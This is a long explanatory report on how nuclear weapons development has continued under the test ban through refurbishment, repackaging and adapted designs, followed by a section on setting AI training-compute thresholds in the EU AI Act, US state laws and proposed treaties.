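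The president's order did not change the technical assessment. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, supported the latest certification before a Senate committee and saw no need to test warheads (Air Force Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). That week Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration was still considering how to carry out the order, and he did not rule out full underground explosions. In May Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no need for explosive tests, but he and Brandon Williams of the NNSA acknowledged that the president could still choose to hold them (Salem, *Wright*, 2026).

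### Do untested changes add up?

Mark Schneider, whose claims about Russian tests appear above, is a leading critic of stewardship. He compares it to putting an aircraft into service without a flight test. He believes that reliability has declined over more than thirty years without testing, that the yearly certification has become a "quasi-political exercise", and that the laboratories have an interest in defending a costly programme.

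The concern about accumulated changes is the strongest part of the case. The youngest American warhead is more than 36 years old, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons*. Plutonium ages, explosives change chemically, and factories replace parts with slightly different ones. Each difference may be too small to matter by itself, but today's warheads are no longer identical to any device tested in Nevada.

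This would be serious if the errors were related, as the invented numbers above show. Suppose that ten small changes each add 3 units of uncertainty to the warhead with a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 6. If the ten errors are unrelated, the total uncertainty is √(36 + 90), or about 11, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is still 2.7. If they all push the same way, the total is 36, which exceeds the margin, and the warhead might fail. The sceptics' argument therefore holds even if no single change is dangerous, as long as the errors share a cause, such as a mistake in the code that affects every estimate in the same direction.

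Miller replies, in part, that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests" and that almost no stockpiled weapon was tested as the military intended to use it. There were also too few tests to establish reliability statistically. To be 95 per cent confident that a device works at least 95 per cent of the time, an experimenter needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. The United States never tested one warhead type nearly that many times. Designers would learn little about the whole stockpile from one or two new tests, and Miller fears that a success would make them overconfident.

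Miller also disputes that the changes go unexamined. Scientists can measure aged explosives directly, compare old plutonium with new in small experiments, and then check whether the effect is large compared with the margin. He says that the risk has been minimal in every case so far, and that the laboratories raise margins whenever they can by methods that do not add plutonium. He estimates that nuclear testing cost the equivalent of $1.6 billion a year in the mid-1980s, four times the current cost of running NIF, and says that resuming it would take money from the work that finds faults.

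Miller led Livermore and helped create stewardship, so he has a stake in it. But he has at least changed his mind publicly, since in 1992 he opposed tighter limits on testing and told Congress that the country was not ready for them. He also concedes that the method works only while modifications stay close to designs in the test records and have enough margin. The laboratories are now beginning to work on warheads that differ from tested ones in some details, and he places the questions they raise somewhere between routine ageing and an entirely new concept.

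In 1997 the physicist Ray Kidder had proposed avoiding this problem by having the laboratories focus on being able to rebuild existing warheads and not experiment with new designs, which would be less reliable and less safe without tests. The laboratories answered that they also needed to preserve scientific skill. Kidder's approach would have limited changes to the warheads, but it depended on factories being able to reproduce parts and materials made decades earlier.

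Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, accepts that the annual assessment is careful but questions its scope. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?* (2026), he points out that it applies to the warheads the United States already has. He leaves open whether the country will need new kinds, such as very-low-yield weapons or ones for attacking deep bunkers, some of which might require explosive tests. His answer to whether the United States needs to test is "it depends". This fits Miller's condition, since calculation is weakest for designs far from anything in the records.

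Miller doubts that a few demonstration explosions would settle the matter, but he agrees with the critics that people outside the laboratories should examine the evidence. He recommends that the government order an extensive external review with access to the classified data. The last such review took place in 1999.

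## Judging whether weapons development has continued since 1996

Since the test ban opened for signature in 1996, the United States has built five new versions of older warheads, France has put two new warheads into service and Britain has begun work on one. Governments usually call this modernisation, while many disarmament campaigners call it the development of new weapons, which the treaty was meant to constrain, according to its preamble. The treaty bans explosions but does not define a new warhead, so its text cannot settle which description is right.

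### A scale from repair to new physics

One way to compare these programmes is to ask how far a warhead's nuclear parts depart from parts that have worked in a nuclear test. Ordered in this way, the possible changes run from the most modest to the most ambitious:

- **Refurbishment.** Engineers replace ageing parts and leave the nuclear design alone.
- **Repackaging.** Engineers give existing nuclear parts a new casing, fuze or guidance system, or leave out a component, so that the weapon can do something new.
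- **Remanufacture.** A factory makes the pit or other nuclear parts afresh, to a design that has exploded in a test.
- **Adapted design.** Designers create a new set of nuclear parts but stay close to designs that have exploded.
- **Untested physics.** The warhead relies on a process or arrangement that no nuclear test has shown to work.

An old test is direct evidence about a refurbished or repackaged warhead, because the nuclear parts are much the same. For an adapted design, the laboratories must calculate how each difference affects the yield, and they need a margin large enough to cover errors in the calculation. If a warhead relies on untested physics, they have no explosion to check the calculation against.

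The scale measures dependence on the test record, not military usefulness. A repackaged bomb with the same nuclear parts may destroy targets that the original could not.

American officials draw a simpler distinction, numbering the phases of a new warhead programme from 1 to 6 and the phases of changes to an existing weapon from 6.1 to 6.6. The W93, which the Department of Energy planned to move into Phase 3 at the start of fiscal 2027, is therefore officially a new warhead, while the W87-1, which is in Phase 6.3, is a modification. In these names, W stands for a missile warhead and B for a bomb, and the number after the hyphen identifies the version.

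| Warhead | First unit or entry into service | Main change | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 (US) | 1997 | Hardened casing that can enter the ground | Repackaging |
| W76-1 (US) | 2008 | New parts for old, and a better fuze | Refurbishment and repackaging |
| TNA (France) | 2009 | New design from a tested concept | Adapted design |
| TNO (France) | 2016 | New design from a tested concept | Adapted design |
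| W76-2 (US) | 2019 | Much lower yield | Repackaging |
| B61-12 (US) | 2021 | Guided tail | Repackaging |
| B61-13 (US) | 2025 | Guided tail and higher yield | Repackaging |
| W87-1 (US) | Planned for fiscal 2033 | Newly made pits | Remanufacture, with some changes of design |
| W93 (US) | Planned for fiscal 2035 | New nuclear parts | Adapted design |
| Astraea (Britain) | Late 2030s or later | New nuclear parts | Adapted design |
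| Reliable Replacement Warhead (US) | Cancelled in 2009 | New nuclear parts, more margin | Adapted design |
| B94 (US) | No date | Not public | Cannot be judged |

### Old nuclear parts with new uses

The first disputed case was the B61-11, which entered the American stockpile in 1997. Engineers gave an existing bomb, the B61-7, a heavily reinforced shell so that it could bury itself before exploding, as The War Zone's *New Nuclear Bunker Buster Bomb Plans Revealed* describes. An underground explosion sends much more of its energy into the ground than one above the surface, so the bomb threatens bunkers that the B61-7 could not reach. Officials called it a modification, which was true of the nuclear parts, but critics also correctly said that the United States had gained a new military capability within a year of signing the treaty.

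Better accuracy has had a similar effect. Analysts estimate a weapon's destructive power against a hardened target as its yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. The B61-12 has a guided tail and a maximum yield reportedly of 50 kilotons, against about 360 for the B61-7. With about 7.2 times less yield, it has to land roughly twice as close to do the same damage, which a guided tail can achieve. The formula works less well for very deep targets, and The War Zone reports that the United States dropped its plan to replace the B61-11 with the B61-12.

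The B61-13 combines the guided tail with a yield close to that of the B61-7, some of which it replaces. The first unit was completed in May 2025. In War on the Rocks' *Why the Nuclear Gravity Bomb Has Gotten a Reboot* (2025), an official responsible for the stockpile counted thirteen variants of the B61 over sixty years. He wrote that the B61-13 would threaten certain hard and large-area targets, and called it a "steppingstone" to a more definitive solution. That purpose goes well beyond maintaining an old weapon.

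The W76-1, a submarine warhead, shows how hard it can be to separate refurbishment from improvement. Its stated purpose was to extend the life of a 1970s warhead, but engineers, who completed the work by the end of 2018, also fitted a new fuze. The fuze measures the warhead's height during descent and adjusts the moment of detonation, so that a warhead about to overshoot its target can still destroy it by exploding above it. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol, analysts outside government, estimated in 2017 that the fuze had roughly tripled the power of American ballistic missiles against hard targets. Their estimate depends on assumed accuracies and target strengths, because the real values are secret, but the mechanism is plausible and involves no change to the nuclear parts.

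The United States went in the other direction with the W76-2, cutting the yield from around 90 kilotons to an estimated five to seven. Outside analysts assume engineers disabled the secondary or replaced it with inert material, so only the primary explodes. Every full test of the W76 had also tested its primary, which would explain why the laboratories could produce this weapon quickly. The Trump administration announced the plan in early 2018, the first unit was ready in February 2019, and the Pentagon confirmed a year later that the warhead was at sea.

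Two further programmes reuse the W80, a cruise-missile warhead. The W80-4 will go on a new air-launched missile, with a first unit due by September 2027. The W80-5 will go on a missile launched from ships or submarines. The Department of Energy writes that the "aggressive program schedule" for the W80-5 dictates a design that borrows heavily from weapons already in service and needs only limited testing and analysis. The short schedule therefore keeps the design close to what past nuclear tests have shown.

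### Making the nuclear parts again

Weapon scientists have argued for decades about whether remanufacture can produce an exact copy. In 1978 three of them wrote to President Carter that the United States could go to great lengths to reproduce old parts. If safety rules banned a material, they suggested, the few workers who needed it could wear plastic suits. Livermore took the opposite view in a 1987 report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*: "Exact replication, especially of older systems, is impossible." Batches of material differ, suppliers close, and the original drawings did not record every detail that might matter.

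If Livermore was right, a remanufactured pit always differs slightly from the original, and the laboratories must calculate whether the difference matters. How soon they must do so depends on how long the old pits last. The NNSA had estimated that it would take at least 45 to 60 years for plutonium ageing to impair them. A study released in November 2006 put the minimum lifetime of most types of primary at more than 100 years, which removed much of the urgency of making new pits.

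The W87-1 will be the main American case. It is a modified version of the existing W87 and will replace the W78, one of the oldest warheads in the stockpile, on the Air Force's planned Sentinel missile. Los Alamos approved the first new pit for it in 2024. The laboratories can test the plutonium in subcritical experiments, but nobody will explode a complete W87-1.

This step has taken so long mainly because the United States lost the ability to make pits in quantity, rather than because of the ban. It stopped work at its Rocky Flats plant in 1989, three years before its last nuclear test, and has been trying to regain that ability ever since. The Department of Energy aims to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, and a House committee has proposed 180 a year by 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget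 and Policy Issues* (2026).

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s the NNSA tried to go further, with a new design that it argued would make a return to testing less likely. Cold War designers had packed as much yield as they could into each pound, and Linton Brooks, then head of the agency, said this had left their warheads "very close to performance cliffs". He feared that decades of small replacements would carry them further from the devices tested in Nevada. A roomier, heavier warhead could have more margin from the start, along with safer materials and parts that were easier to make.

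Congress started the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) programme in fiscal 2005 with $9 million that the administration had not requested. According to the Congressional Research Service, Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said in June 2007 that the programme made it more likely that the United States could continue its testing moratorium, though she gave no guarantee.

Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Livermore's design on 2 March 2007. According to the physicist David Hafemeister, Livermore's design was more cautious and had been tested before, while the more inventive Los Alamos design had never been exploded. The NNSA said the RRW would have the same military capabilities as the warhead it replaced.

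The House Appropriations Committee asked JASON to examine the basic premise of the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, that the United States could design, build, certify and deploy a new warhead without a nuclear test. JASON's full report is secret, but it published a summary in the autumn of 2007. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, the summary showed that the design's nuclear components had gone through full tests before the moratorium. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that JASON still concluded, "Certification is not yet assured."

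JASON's reasons concerned the distance between the new warhead and the old tests. Lewis (2007), in *JASON Questions RRW*, reproduced its main recommendations:

- develop numerical measures of how closely the new design was connected to the old test data;
- carry out more hydrodynamic and other non-nuclear experiments than the NNSA had planned;
- improve the codes until they could predict how the device would fail and where their own predictions stopped being valid;
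- study how the new materials would age and interact over several decades.

The panel also had doubts about the manufacturing process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*. Lewis thought the NNSA's plan might have produced a warhead that nobody could certify without a test. The agency replied that, with the extra work JASON recommended, it could still establish whether the warhead could be certified without one. JASON's published findings don't settle the question. They do show that having exploded a design's components in past tests was not enough by itself, which is the best public evidence of how demanding an adapted design is. The JASON scientists had access to the classified data and did not work for the laboratory whose design they were judging. But the evidence is nearly twenty years old, and both the codes and the experiments have improved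 since.

Congress gave the NNSA none of the $88.8 million it requested for the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme in fiscal 2008, and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in its 2010 budget. Opponents had argued that it was expensive, that the military had no requirement for a new weapon, and that an untested warhead might increase the pressure to test. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, called the programme a "slippery slope" to new weapons and accused the laboratories of using it to protect jobs. The Arms Control Association's *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead* noted that independent reviews could not assure certification without tests.

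In 2009 JASON re-examined the argument that had launched the RRW programme and found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had so far made the deployed warheads harder to certify. Kristensen and Oelrich read this as an unambiguous rejection of the case for replacement. The ban helped to defeat the RRW by making it more expensive to prove that the warhead would work, but the decision to stop was political, because Congress could have paid for the extra experiments if it had wanted the warhead.

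The NNSA also eventually gave up a later plan to replace four missile warheads with three "interoperable" ones that both the Navy and the Air Force could use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *JASON Critiques the 3+2 Nuclear Stockpile Plan* opposed the plan, and critics objected that it would pair primaries and secondaries that had never exploded together. The W87-1 took over the role of the first of the three interoperable warheads.

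### Adapted designs in France, Britain and the United States

France has introduced two new warheads without exploding either in its final form, something the United States attempted and abandoned. It introduced the TNA, for air-launched missiles, in 2009 and the TNO, for submarine missiles, in 2016. The French government certified both with its simulation programme.

France's TNA and TNO warheads are still closely tied to nuclear tests. In its last Pacific test series, in 1995 and 1996, France tested a "robust" concept, a design with enough margin to tolerate small differences between the tested device and later ones. It then adapted that concept for both warheads. French scientists knew the ban was coming and collected the data they would need before France signed. A state without such a final series could not simply follow the French example.

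Britain's Astraea warhead, also called the A21, will be a stricter trial of development without nuclear explosions. The government announced in 2020 that it would replace its existing submarine warhead, and officials describe Astraea as the first British warhead developed without such explosions. Britain carried out only 45 tests, the last in 1991. But it exchanges weapon data with the United States under a 1958 agreement, and the two countries are developing Astraea and the W93 in parallel, each inside an American-designed shell called the Mk7. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much of Britain's confidence in Astraea rests on British evidence.

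The W93, a warhead for American submarines, is the first to receive a new W number since the Cold War. The Department of Energy selected its major subsystems and components in fiscal 2025 and requested $1.1 billion for it for fiscal 2027, an increase of 37 per cent. Officials have said that its key nuclear components will draw on designs that the United States has already tested and deployed, and that it will need no nuclear explosion. If that description is accurate, the W93 belongs among the adapted designs. Nobody outside the classified programme can check how close the components are to the tested ones, or whether anyone tested them in this combination.

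### The B94 and the other programmes of 2026

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft spending document that listed $77.108 million for a bomb called the B94. The document gave no further details, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Lists $77.1 Million for New B94 Nuclear Bomb* (2026). The last new American bomb to receive a designation was the B90, which the government cancelled in September 1991. The B94 funding was a committee proposal that Congress had not enacted.

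The B94 is probably the new name for the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered, which the NNSA describes as an option against hard and deeply buried targets. Lewis made that connection and suggested that the bomb would replace the very powerful B83-1. TASS's *For first time in decades, new designation appears for US free-fall nuclear* noted that officials had not confirmed the link. The Air Force also received $39 million in fiscal 2025 and $57 million in fiscal 2026 for its share of the work on a new bunker-buster prototype, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*.

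Even if the link is right, the B94 could belong almost anywhere on the scale. The War Zone thought the bomb would most likely adapt elements of the B61-11, B61-12 and B61-13, which would make it another repackaged bomb. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it "clearly a new capability", but a repackaged bomb can also provide a new capability. He also doubted how well it would work, because a 2005 National Academies study had found that no penetrating weapon could reliably destroy targets deeper than about 700 metres.

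The Energy Department's request for fiscal 2027 put the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered in a $99.8 million line called Future Programs, along with production assessments for two other projects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* suggested that those two might be a warhead called WXX and a future sea-based one, and described all three as "novel" designs, though no public description of their nuclear parts exists. One of the defence bills before Congress in 2026 would authorise up to two new or modified weapons. The request for American weapons activities rose from $9.2 billion for fiscal 2017 to $27.4 billion for fiscal 2027, without adjusting for inflation, though much of the increase is for factories and other buildings.

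### Russia and China

Russia says it has not tested since 1990. It has since introduced several new missiles, including the land-based Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava, and must have supplied warheads for them. Russia is thought to rebuild its warheads every ten to fifteen years, far more often than the United States does, and therefore to have kept its pit factories running. It is not publicly known whether the warheads on the newer missiles are copies of Soviet ones, adaptations or something more ambitious.

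China's last declared test was on 29 July 1996, two months before it signed the treaty. Western analysts believe that its final test series, which began in 1992, produced smaller warheads for mobile and submarine missiles. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth requires many new pits, but it is almost no evidence of new designs, because a state can make hundreds of warheads from one tested design. China has also begun to put several warheads on one missile, which requires small warheads. These are either remanufactured versions of designs it tested in the 1990s or designs that go beyond what it has tested.

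American accusations of secret testing make the record harder to interpret. If Russia or China has been running small supercritical tests, its warheads are not evidence of what a state can develop without such tests.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, studied these questions in 2002 and again in 2012. The 2002 panel examined what states could achieve with explosions of different sizes and whether others would detect them. It concluded that America's adversaries could not significantly advance their nuclear capabilities through tests too small to detect, and that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing.

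The panel separated states with long test records from those with short ones. Without any nuclear yield, even an inexperienced state could develop a simple fission weapon, heavy and inefficient but usable. With explosions of up to one or two kilotons, which a state might hide in some circumstances, an experienced designer could partly develop a primary for a thermonuclear weapon. Developing and fully testing new thermonuclear designs would require explosions above 20 kilotons, which a state could not expect to hide.

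The 2012 study concluded that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to field new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several explosions of many kilotons, which others would probably detect. It also concluded that other states could not be confident in modern two-stage weapons without tests of that size. According to the study, the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable if it kept paying for the necessary people and facilities.

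Both studies concern confidence that a warhead will work, and a government may accept less confidence than American scientists would. A state could field an unproven warhead and hope that its enemies assume it works. According to both studies, designs outside a state's test experience need testing, which leaves room to adapt designs within that experience without new tests. How much Russia and China could adapt their designs this way depends on records that they keep secret.

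The history of the newer nuclear states gives the studies some independent support. North Korea told China to expect about four kilotons from its first test, in 2006, and got less than one. By its sixth, in 2017, most estimates exceeded 100 kilotons. Its designers probably could not have made that progress without the explosions in between. India announced a successful thermonuclear test in May 1998, but foreign seismologists doubted the yield, and K. Santhanam, a senior scientist in the test programme, said in 2009 that the device had fallen well short. Other Indian officials disagreed, and the dispute remains unresolved because India has not tested since.

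Neither country has signed the treaty, so it can have restrained them only through its political effects. India faced sanctions in 1998 and would probably face a severe diplomatic backlash if it tested again. Israel is believed to have dozens of warheads without any confirmed test. A test ban therefore cannot stop a determined state from building a first bomb, but it makes a compact, high-yield bomb much harder to trust.

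### The dispute over the ban's purpose

In August 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council published *End Run*, a sharp early criticism of stewardship. Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie used the Energy Department's own plans to argue that the government intended to keep designing and modifying warheads under the treaty. They expected simulation and laboratory experiments to let the United States evade the ban's purpose while obeying its words, and they expected other states to notice. India had made a similar complaint in Geneva the year before.

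*End Run*'s account of the programme's intentions has held up well. GAO writes that in the early 1990s stewardship focused on inspecting the stockpile and extending its life, and that the NNSA now focuses on sustaining and modernising weapons at the same time. Los Alamos is preparing a subcritical experiment on a new primary designed by its own designers. Yet the United States has put no warhead with newly designed nuclear parts into service since *End Run* appeared. The laboratories kept their ability to design weapons, as *End Run* predicted, but they have needed decades to turn it into weapons.

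Disarmament lawyers at groups such as the Western States Legal Foundation, in California, made the broader argument that the stewardship programme was incompatible with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That article requires the parties to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In the lawyers' view, a state that spends billions on better warheads is not acting in good faith.

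A related argument relies on the test ban's preamble. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting a treaty, and a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". If the preamble shows that the test ban's purpose is to constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons, then improving them without test explosions might defeat that purpose.

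The argument from the preamble is weaker than the argument from Article VI. The negotiators rejected India's stronger preamble, and a court would struggle to read into the adopted one a duty that they had refused to write into Article I. The argument from Article VI is stronger because good faith covers a state's conduct as a whole, but the article sets no test for how much modernisation is too much, and no court has ruled that stewardship breaches it.

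Defenders of the ban reply that its critics expect too much of it. The United States fielded dozens of warhead types between 1945 and the late 1980s, but none with a new nuclear design since. Kimball and others credit the ban with blocking new warhead types among the established nuclear powers and slowing newcomers, and the 2012 study supports their claims about the physics.

The timing complicates that claim. The United States cancelled the B90 a year before it stopped testing, and the Congressional Research Service writes that the need for improved warheads fell when the Cold War ended. For twenty years, American governments saw little need for new designs, regardless of the ban. When relations with Russia and China worsened and demand returned, the W93 followed within a few years. If the ban had been the main obstacle to new warheads, rising demand should have led to calls for new tests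 before it led to new programmes. However, the new programmes have stayed close to tested designs, as one would expect if the ban limits the kind of warhead officials are willing to order.

### Which steps the ban has stopped

Refurbishment and repackaging have both continued since 1996, and repackaging has produced the clearest gains in military capability. The ban gave governments no reason to avoid either, because the old tests are still evidence that the nuclear parts work. Remanufacture has also continued in countries that had factories for it, but it stalled in the United States because there was no factory.

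The ban has slowed adapted designs without stopping them. France fielded two after preparing for them with test explosions, and it built in extra margin because it could not test again. JASON's doubts in 2007 show that the same constraint applied in the United States. The W93 and Astraea will be better evidence, because neither had a dedicated test series beforehand, but the first units are about a decade away. Even then, outsiders will know that the laboratories certified them but will have no independent way to confirm that they work.

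Since 1996, no state is known to have fielded a warhead that depends on untested physics. The ban is probably a large part of the reason. In the 1980s, Livermore tried to use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray laser, and needed a series of underground tests to find out whether the idea worked. Nobody could settle such a question today with a simulation code that had not been checked against a comparable explosion. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the motive for such weapons, and public evidence is not enough to separate the two causes.

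The evidence on Russia and China is too thin to place their newer warheads on the scale with any confidence. Given the 2012 findings, the absence of large explosions makes a radically new thermonuclear design unlikely in either country. It does not rule out adapted designs, and it is very weak evidence against simple low-yield weapons, which need the least testing.

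## Setting a training-compute threshold

The weapons laboratories have kept developing warheads by methods that the test ban does not cover, so anyone drafting a limit on AI training should know from the start what development the limit will not cover. Training compute has no natural boundary like criticality, so a drafter has to choose a number of operations, define which operations count towards it, and decide what happens to a developer who exceeds the threshold.

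### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate the compute for a language model from two figures. One is *P*, the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights. The other is *D*, the number of tokens in the training data, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

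C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because DeepSeek published both figures. The model used about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

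6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a rounded figure of 3 × 10^24. It puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24.

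The estimate depends heavily on which parameters *P* counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of them for each token. A regulator who used all 671 billion in the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the EU threshold.

In the other common method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds can use the same calculation to find the most compute a run there could have used.

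A chip can do more operations per second when each one is less precise. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Scher and colleagues count either the raw total or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by doing fewer, more precise operations.

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A run reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Such an error matters little for a model far from the threshold, but developers who want to avoid the extra duties have a reason to aim just below it.

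### The numbers in laws and proposals

Three American states have adopted almost the same frontier AI law. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

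Researchers and campaigners have meanwhile proposed treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four set a numerical threshold: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Duties, monitoring or licensing above | Ban above |
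|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | 10^23 FLOP (basic duties); 10^25 (risk duties) | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; main duties phased in from 2027 and 2028 | 10^26 | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | None stated | 10^25 |
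| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 |

All four laws only impose duties, so a company that meets those duties may train a model with 10^28 FLOP in California or France. Only the proposals would ban training above a limit, and their limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

In the EU, a developer whose model will pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, possibly before training begins. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

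American states mainly require disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires any developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish basic facts about a new model and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish its methods for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. From 2028 it must also pay for a yearly outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in American law. The provision closest to a prohibition bars these large companies from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee.

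The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be far more intrusive. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, the run would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body exempted it, for example because the model was for self-driving cars or medicine.

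### Why the numbers differ

The American figure of 10^26 comes from the 2023 executive order (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 no known model had passed it, while about 20 had passed the EU's 10^25. In 2026 only a handful exceeded 10^26, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The federal government has avoided choosing a number, and its voluntary scheme for frontier models leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

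The EU faces pressure to raise its threshold. Training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, and Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The amending regulation that took effect in July did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

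Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this level will change as the field advances. As developers use more compute, the threshold has to rise to keep covering only the leading models. A treaty meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger needs a threshold that falls, because better methods will let developers reach that level with less compute. Negotiators who have not agreed on the purpose could accept the same initial figure and then disagree over every revision.

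Scher and colleagues have the second purpose, which is why their limit is so low. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose 10^24 because they expect models trained below it with current methods to be safe, and because it leaves some room for better methods. This limit would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-V3. They cite the 150-kiloton cap of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical limit. For setting a limit below what states have already built, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing warships.

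A low limit is also harder to check. In an open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, satellite images reliably revealed data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but not smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips needs cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Running at half speed, those 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days but would take more than six years to reach 10^26, so a hidden site of that size could hardly break a limit set at the higher level. On this evidence, a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 is much closer to being verifiable than one of 10^24.

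Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by limiting chips as well. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. The plan therefore depends on finding every existing cluster above that limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part of enforcing any such treaty.

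Miotti and colleagues would also cap the speed of computing at 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. A run would need about three years to reach their common limit of 10^27 FLOP under the first cap and about four months under the second, which would give other governments time to notice.

### Which compute counts

A total is meaningful only if everyone adds up the same things. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the European Commission interprets this as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

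| Compute used for | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
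| Testing the model for dangers or faults | No |
| Research that leads only to better training methods | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

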